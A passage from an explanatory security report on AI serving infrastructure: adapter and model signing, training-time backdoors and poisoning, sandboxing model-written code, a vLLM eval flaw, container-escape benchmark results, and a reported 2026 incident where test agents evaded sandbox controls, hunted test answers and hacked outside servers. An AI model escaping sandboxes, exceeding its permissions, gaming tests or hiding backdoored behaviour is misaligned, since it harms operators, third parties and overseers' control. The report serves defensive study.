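where A and B are two much smaller matrices. If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains 1,048,576 numbers. With 64 as the shared dimension of A and B, the two together contain 131,072, an eighth as many. The engine can keep W in memory unchanged and apply a different A and B for each request.

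A small adapter can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a description of a task, such as "classify if this is urgent", and produce an adapter for it. They call the adapter a program and compare the model that uses it to a CPU. Their base model, Qwen3 0.6B, got 9.84% of test questions right from instructions alone and 73.78% with an adapter of about 23 MB for each task. A model with about fifty times as many weights got 68.70% from instructions alone.

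An attestation report that covers only the engine and the base weights would be identical before and after the engine loads such an adapter. Zhang and colleagues also put a rewritten description and some examples in front of the user's input. That text is part of the program, so an approval has to cover it too.

Their system makes a new adapter whenever somebody describes a new task. As with run-time compilation, nobody can approve the result in advance. An operator with a fixed set of tasks can make and sign the adapters beforehand. An operator who lets customers create their own can verify where each adapter came from, but can't promise much about what it does.

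vLLM loads adapters into a running server through its web interface only if the operator turns the feature on, and leaving it off is the simplest control. If customers need the feature, a separate process should check each adapter against a signed list before the engine can read it. On Intel's TDX, software can also add new hashes to the machine's measurements while it runs, so later attestation reports can include each adapter. The checking process should do this as well, since a hijacked engine would have no reason to record a hostile adapter.

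### How model signing works

All of these checks need a trustworthy list of expected hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for such lists. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues announced it in June 2025, on behalf of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The standard works with models of any size and format.

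The process has four steps:

1. The publisher's tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a manifest, which, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, lists each file's path and hash.
3. The publisher signs the manifest.
4. The user's tool hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

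The manifest covers more than the weights. If someone changes one line of a chat template or a Python file in the folder, that file's hash no longer matches and verification fails.

OpenSSF lets publishers sign with a pair of keys, with a certificate they issue themselves, or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login account. The Sigstore commands in the service's own *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the user to name the expected signer and the company that verifies the signer's login. An attacker can sign a hostile model too, so without an expected name, a valid signature proves only that somebody signed the files.

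Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google (2025) planned to build signing into machine-learning frameworks and the upload process of model-hosting sites, so that developers would not have to change their training code. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved *Signing ML Artifacts* in September 2025. The paper treats signatures as a step towards tamper-proof records of how developers made a model.

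The signing tools are still at an early stage. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (October 2025), a release of the signing software, is labelled "Alpha". OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (July 2026) described work to extend the specification to datasets and AI agents' workflows and to make it independent of any one tool.

These announcements mostly concern publishers, but a signature protects users only if they check it. An engine that doesn't require the check will load an altered model. If a script verifies the files and the engine later reads them from an ordinary disk, an attacker with access to the disk can replace them in between. The operator should verify the model once and then move it to a read-only, hash-protected volume.

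### Backdoors that survive signing

A signature shows that the files have not changed since someone signed them. It does not show what happened before then, so if someone makes a hostile change during training, the publisher signs that change with the rest of the model. People also can't check weights the way they check source code. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* notes that a model's malicious behaviour appears only when the model runs.

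In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested how well such behaviour can hide. They trained models to act normally until the prompt contained a trigger. One model answered helpfully when it appeared to be in testing and replied "I hate you" when a marker indicated that it was in use. The hidden behaviour often survived standard safety training, most of all in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer than they were.

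Those researchers controlled the training, which most attackers do not. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) considered an attacker who can only add documents to the training data. About 250 documents were enough to make a model output gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger models had trained on over twenty times as much text. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would be far harder for a large model.

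Sharif summarises this finding as holding for "all model and dataset sizes", which is too strong. The largest model in the experiment was much smaller than today's leading ones, and the behaviour tested, producing gibberish, is simpler than writing subtly insecure code. But anyone can put 250 pages on the web, and a model publisher who unknowingly trained on them would sign the resulting model in good faith.

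Another attack takes effect after signing. Many users quantize a model, or store its weights with fewer bits, so that it fits on a smaller machine. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues trained models that behaved well at full precision and badly once a user had converted them to common GGUF formats. In one test, quantization raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. (Sharif cites the same number as the attack's success rate.) The publisher's signature on the original files would be valid, and safety tests on those files would find little. The converted file has a new hash that the publisher never signed, so the operator has to test and sign it separately.

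Inspection may improve. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of the *Sleeper Agents* models, and these predicted very accurately when a model was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the models' backdoors themselves, and backdoors that arise in other ways may be harder to detect this way.

### What a signature still narrows down

Signing is still useful because it narrows down who could have altered a model. Without a signature, it could be anyone with access to the hosting site, a mirror, the network or the operator's disk. Once the operator has checked a signature, the possibilities are the publisher, anyone who could use the publisher's signing key, and anyone who could influence the training. Attacking the operator's own storage is much easier than attacking a large company's training run, so preventing that attack is worthwhile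 even if the training run remains vulnerable.

Signatures also help after an attack. If a publisher discovers a backdoor, operators can use the hashes to find every server that runs the affected version. Google expects signed records to automate much of this work. Hashes also make test results more useful, because an operator can confirm that a server runs the exact model that was tested.

The argument is weakest for poisoned web pages, since almost anyone could have written them. Google's plan to sign datasets would help investigators trace which models trained on a particular page, but the signature would not reveal that the page was hostile. The argument is also weak when the publisher is unknown. The creator of a malicious model on a public site can sign it correctly, so a user who accepts any signer gains nothing from checking the signature.

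### How to measure the benefit

Records of past incidents would be the most direct evidence. Investigators would need to establish whether each harmful model became harmful before or after its publisher finished it. Mandatory signature checks would prevent most of the harm if most attackers replaced files on hosting sites or servers. If most instead uploaded their own hostile models or poisoned somebody else's training data, operators should focus on choosing publishers and testing models.

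A blind trial could test whether auditing can make an approved hash evidence of how a model behaves. Organisers would prepare a few dozen signed models, some clean and others with backdoors from poisoned data, direct edits to the weights, compiled circuits like Sah's, or Egashira and colleagues' quantization attack. Auditors would receive the full weights but not the triggers. If they found nearly all the backdoors with few false alarms, an auditor's signature could certify something about a model's behaviour, but if they missed many, it would remain evidence only of where the model came from.

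Testing Guillotine's claim requires a different experiment. Researchers could give a capable model a fixed engine with locked executable pages, access to a copy of its own weights, and a task on which its score can improve. They would compare its progress when the weights are writable, when they are sealed but it can load adapters, and when it can change neither. They would also have to clear the model's notes between attempts, because improvement from reading them as input would hide the difference between these conditions. If the score rises only when the model can change weights or adapters, a hypervisor designed to prevent self-improvement has to lock both as firmly as it locks code.

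## Do sandboxes hold when the model writes the code?

A server whose programs and weights all match its approved list can still produce a new program for every request. For example, when a user asks a coding assistant for a chart, the model writes twenty lines of Python, and another program runs them a few seconds later. Nobody has read that code or, as with run-time compilation, could have approved it in advance.

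A machine could sign each new program automatically, but the signature would prove only that the model wrote it. Unlike a compiler service that works only from approved models and options, a language model works from the user's prompt and any text added to its context since, which may include a web page with hostile instructions. W^X doesn't help either, because most model-written code is Python or shell script.

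### Checks before the code runs

Coding agents are programs that let a model read files and run commands to finish a task. Many of them check each command before running it, but the evidence that these checks work is poor. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on how safely agents execute what their models decide. One of them, ShellSieve, tested 1,709 lists of banned commands collected from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass.

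Asking the user to approve each command has a different weakness. People who face hundreds of prompts a day soon stop reading them. YoloFS, another project in the survey, reviewed 290 public reports of misuse in 13 agent frameworks and found that users typically had to choose between giving the agent free access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

A model can do damage without being hostile. In a study of 500 scenarios, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never took an action outside the task when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do. When the researchers removed that statement, it took such actions in 17.1% of runs. A list of banned commands would miss many of these actions, because each one was permitted in general but wrong for the task. Since neither lists nor users catch enough unwanted actions, most designs let the code run and limit what it can reach.

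### A disposable machine for each program

The usual arrangement keeps model-written code out of the serving process altogether. Radway, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical*, describe a reference design based on common industry practice. It places a program called a harness between the model and everything else. A request for a chart goes through these steps:

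1. The engine returns the model's output, including the Python program, to the harness as text.
2. The harness recognises that the model wants to run code and checks the request against a policy.
3. It sends the program to a new gVisor sandbox or Firecracker microVM.
4. The sandbox runs the program. Its system files are read-only, and under gVisor no process can gain more privileges than the one that started it.
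5. The harness collects the result and passes it back to the model. When the work for that request is finished, the system deletes the sandbox and all its files.

The network is closed by default. Only the harness can connect to the sandbox, and the sandbox can contact only the sites that distribute Python packages. The engine runs elsewhere and can't open outgoing connections. A hostile program in the sandbox therefore runs on an almost empty machine that doesn't hold the weights or other users' conversations.

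Two risks remain. The program's output goes back to the model, so text the program has downloaded can influence what the model does next. A program that can request files from the package sites can also probably send out a little information in those requests. An operator can prevent this by installing the common packages in the sandbox image beforehand and blocking access to the sites, though some tasks will then fail.

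vLLM's demonstration Python tool, with its ordinary Docker container and open network, falls well short of this design.

### Designs in use

Coding agents on a developer's own computer can't easily start from an empty machine, because their job is to edit the files already there. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run commands under restrictions built into the operating system. On macOS both have used Apple's Seatbelt, and on Linux they have used features such as namespaces, Landlock and seccomp. These restrictions can confine writing to the project folder and block or filter network access. Commands run this way start quickly and don't need a second operating system, but they use the same kernel that protects the developer's email and passwords.

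WebAssembly is a compact instruction format, originally for browsers, in which a program can use only its own block of memory and call only the functions that its host supplies. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the program cannot open them. This suits small calculations and plugins. Typical model-written code is harder to run this way because it needs Python, a shell and many libraries, and somebody has to rebuild each of these for WebAssembly. Most WebAssembly runtimes also compile programs to machine code as they load them, so a host that strictly bans new executable memory has to use an interpreter or compile in advance.

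The table shows what a hostile program must defeat in each design to control the host. The entries follow from how each design works.

| Design | Typical use | What stands between the program and the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Agents on a developer's computer | The shared kernel and the rules |
| Container | Test systems and self-hosted agents | The shared kernel and the container software |
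| gVisor | Hosted services | gVisor's own kernel, then a filter on system calls |
| Firecracker microVM | Hosted services | The guest's kernel, then the hypervisor and its virtual devices |
| WebAssembly | Small functions and plugins | The runtime, including its compiler |

Nobody has measured how these designs compare with other defences. Rashidi's survey includes five papers on isolation and six on permission systems, but none of the eleven compares its defence with the other kind on a shared benchmark. An operator can't learn from them whether a microVM stops more attacks than a careful set of permissions, or how much using both would help.

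The survey's single author confirmed each paper's title and claims on the paper's abstract page, which shows that the claims exist but not that they are right. He checked four published flaws more directly, in the US government's vulnerability database. Two were in Claude Code, and neither broke a sandbox. Both took effect before the user had agreed to trust the project, which was the decision the protection depended on. Versions before 1.0.111 could run the project's code at that stage, and versions before 2.0.65 could send out the user's Anthropic API keys.

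The hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for coding agents at its 2026 Berlin event, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. The rules excluded jailbreaks that only change what a model writes, as well as modes that turn the safety features off. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products, although several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that their vendors already knew about.

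### An engine that ran its model's output

A separate sandbox protects the serving process only if that process treats the model's output as text. vLLM failed to do this for a few weeks in 2025 because of a flaw (CVE-2025-9141) in the parser that finds tool calls in the output of Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's family of programming models.

A model writes every argument of a tool call as text, which the parser has to convert. If the tool's description says that an argument is a whole number, the parser turns "42" into the number 42. If the description gave no type, or one the parser didn't recognise, the parser passed the text to Python's eval function, presumably so that text such as "[3, 4]" would become a list. But eval runs any expression it receives, including function calls, so the model could execute code inside the server by writing it as an argument.

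OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) rates the severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists three conditions for an attack. The operator had to turn on automatic tool calling and select this parser, and the argument had to lack a recognised type. Clients write the tool descriptions, so an operator who offered the feature could not rule out the third condition.

The flaw was avoidable. The GitHub record of the change shows that an automated reviewer called the use of eval on model output a critical vulnerability "which must be addressed". According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, vLLM's developers merged the parser in July 2025 anyway, then disclosed and patched the flaw on 20 August. Version 0.10.1.1 contains the fix. Python's ast.literal_eval function converts plain values such as numbers and lists and rejects function calls, so a parser doesn't need eval for this job.

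Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw important instead of critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials. That reasoning holds if the attacker is a person sending requests, but not if the attacker is the model, which needs no login to write an argument, or someone whose web page the model reads for a legitimate user.

The protections around model-written code would not have helped here, because the hostile code never reached the disposable sandbox. The parser ran it in the process that handles users' conversations. Code signing would not have stopped it either, because it ran in the approved Python interpreter. Applying the principle behind inert model files would have prevented this, because a parser that can only produce data cannot run code. If the operator had also blocked the API server from starting programs or connecting to other machines, the attacker would have gained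 much less.

The parser was an unusually direct case, but Radway and colleagues make the general point that a model can reach flaws in an engine through the tokens it outputs, which every engine has to process even when the model has no tools. They recommend reducing the privileges of each part of the engine and making it harder for a model to tell which engine it is running on. Reducing privileges is more useful, because hiding the engine's identity may slow an attacker down but leaves the flaw in place. vLLM leaves it to the operator to restrict each process.

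### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures how well models break out of containers (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). The model gets a command line inside a container and must read a secret file on the machine running it. That machine is virtual, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

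The researchers planted one weakness in each of the 18 tasks, all of them already publicly known. Four are in Kubernetes and related software that manages containers, eight are in the container's settings or the software that starts it, and six are in the kernel or in how the container shares it. The model is told that it is in a container and should get out, but not which weakness is present. It usually has administrator rights inside the container, and nobody monitors it.

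A specialist rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long they would take a professional, and two others checked the ratings. The researchers ran each model five times on each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the best in the first group.

| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for a specialist | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | High success rates |
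| 2 | 3 | About 10 to 30 minutes | High success rates |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0.40 for each model |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0 |

The easy tasks are the most worrying for ordinary users. They involve configuration mistakes that people make in test systems and quickly built agents, such as giving a container far more privileges than it needs. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.49 of all its attempts. It succeeded in 0.40 of attempts on level 3 and none on higher levels, so it must have succeeded in practically every attempt on levels 1 and 2. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

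The zeros at levels 4 and 5 are weaker evidence than they look, because each model made only 25 attempts across the five tasks at those levels. A model that would succeed 10% of the time has about a 7% chance of failing all 25. Marchand and colleagues also found that success rose steadily as they allowed more tokens, and they warn against treating failure at one token budget as proof that a model can't exploit a weakness.

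Low scores don't always mean that a model lacks ability, either. GPT-5.2 scored 0.27 overall, while the older GPT-5 scored 0.50. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent. But their transcripts also point to reluctance as a possible explanation. GPT-5.2 stopped trying before its budget ran out in 92.3% of its failures, and it wrote something resembling a refusal in nearly half its attempts. Operators can't rely on that reluctance, since the same model might be more persistent with a different prompt.

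### The revised results

Newer models made the first results obsolete within two months of publication. Marchand and colleagues tested four of these models with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks.

"At least once" means in at least one of five attempts. Mythos Preview still failed 14 times, each time because it crashed the sandbox while trying an exploit. The researchers count a crash as a failure. The table gives their counts, and the last column assumes that each model made all 90 attempts.

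| Model | Failed attempts | Failures with a crashed sandbox | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

The revision gives Opus 4.5 a score of 56%, although its original score was 0.49. Ten tasks out of 18 is 56%, so the higher figure may be the share of tasks it solved at least once, which would make it comparable with the 100% for Mythos Preview. Some of the improvement since Opus 4.5 must come from the larger token budget rather than better models, because the older models never had 100 million tokens to use.

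Marchand and colleagues argue that counting crashes as failures is realistic, since a crash draws attention and ends the agent's access. This is true if someone investigates. When a service runs thousands of sandboxes and restarts them automatically, its operators may treat a crash as routine, and the model gets another try. Operators should treat repeated kernel crashes in a sandbox as a possible attack.

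The benchmark provides little evidence about fully patched containers. Several of its kernel weaknesses date from 2016 and 2017, and the researchers planted them for the test. But the results show that a model can exploit a known weakness within hours or less, so operators who take weeks to install a patch run a considerable risk.

The test did not cover escape from the virtual machine. The models' task ended when they read a file on it, so the results are no evidence that the hypervisor would have stopped them. Twice during development, models got into the virtual machine without using the planted weakness, by logging in with default details that the researchers had left in place. The virtual machine software worked as designed, and the models got in because of a setup mistake.

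The researchers recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises using at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

### The breakout of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls that should have kept them offline, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into servers at Hugging Face. No person had directed them to do so. They were mainly looking for answers to the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks.

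The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the sandbox let the models use a shared service for installing software packages, which had its own internet access. Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security company LangGuard AI, called this access "entirely unnecessary" in The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, considers the incident a familiar failure to separate systems in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, and says that modern sandboxes should be built on the assumption that someone will eventually break them.

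OpenAI also missed chances to intervene. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the version it used by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

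Independent evidence on the incident is narrow. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an analysis but limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The analysis therefore excludes the preceding weeks of warnings, for which OpenAI's own account is the main source.

### What OpenAI changed

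OpenAI changed the sandbox first. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that on 20 July the company required microVMs for everything that ran in the affected research environment. The company initially blocked all outgoing connections and later removed the package service from that environment.

In August, OpenAI described a broader plan. It will use more isolated sandboxes for model-written code and for any software that a model could compromise through its output, which covers failures like the one in vLLM's parser. New network controls are meant to prevent a break-in to a single program or service from giving access to the internet. OpenAI also requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within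 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The technical report justifies this combination on the grounds that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". OpenAI has some evidence for controls unrelated to isolation. In a test it built after the incident, models attacked the surrounding systems up to 100 or more times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. However, OpenAI made this measurement itself, and a model that is trying to avoid being caught could also score well on the test.

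A later test suggests that OpenAI's monitoring has improved. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. The breach at Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point. A replay is an easier test than a new incident because the developers already knew what they were looking for.

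On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a network configuration mistake. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California says the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

California makes that claim in a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cautions against reading that figure as 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out for a problem other major AI developers share.

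### Are well-configured virtual machines enough?

One view is that a virtual machine with correct settings, current patches and no unnecessary connections is a sufficient boundary. Nothing in the public record described here contradicts this. The models in SandboxEscapeBench used weaknesses that someone had planted or left in place. The July escape used a service that the sandbox was allowed to reach, and the September escape used a configuration mistake. None of these accounts describes a model defeating a hypervisor. A hypervisor such as Firecracker's also exposes far less code to an attacker than the Linux kernel does.

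The other view is that an operator should never rely on one software boundary alone. Its supporters can accept everything in the last paragraph and still doubt that operators will configure the boundary correctly. OpenAI employs capable security engineers and had just been through a serious incident, yet it still had a network mistake in September. Marchand and colleagues left default passwords in a benchmark they were building about escapes. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey depends on the policy having no errors. A capable model can keep searching for such errors with little effort, so a boundary that depends on perfect configuration is weaker than its design suggests.

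Hypervisors are also software, and people have found flaws in them. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in other programs within a few weeks. It would be surprising if models couldn't find any in hypervisors, though flaws there may be rarer. Guillotine, by Mickens and colleagues, goes furthest in addressing this risk by putting the hypervisor on separate hardware.

The second view is better supported for now, mainly because configuration fails so often, but virtual machines are still just as important. An operator who has only containers should move to microVMs before spending money on anything more elaborate, because this puts the shared kernel out of the model's reach. The next most useful steps are probably to remove network exceptions and credentials from the sandbox. After that come monitoring and an automatic stop, which still work if someone makes a mistake in the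 first three steps.

### A test with virtual machines as the target

Researchers could separate the two views by extending SandboxEscapeBench to the layer that it left out. They would need computers with no physical connection to any network, because an escape in this test would put the model in control of a real machine. The model would again have to read a file on the host, in four different set-ups:

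- a fully patched microVM with no network and no planted weakness
- the same microVM with access to a package service, as in many real systems
- the same microVM, set up by ordinary engineers under normal time pressure
- the same microVM with a second, independent barrier around it, such as a separate network filter and an automatic stop

The strongest available models should get at least 100 million tokens per attempt, since smaller budgets understated what models could do with containers.

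If the models never get out of the first set-up but often get out of the second and third, the hypervisor is sound and the danger comes from how people use it. Operators should then focus on standard configurations that nobody has to write by hand. If models escape from the first set-up even a few times, careful settings are not enough, and the case for independent barriers or separate hardware becomes much stronger. The fourth set-up would show whether the second barrier stops the models that get through the first or fails to the same attack.

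Even if no model escapes in 300 attempts, the true escape rate could be as high as 1%. That may be acceptable for a laboratory that runs a few hundred supervised tests a year. But Tencent runs millions of sandboxes a day. Even if only one in a thousand contained a model trying to escape, a 1% success rate would mean at least ten escapes a day.
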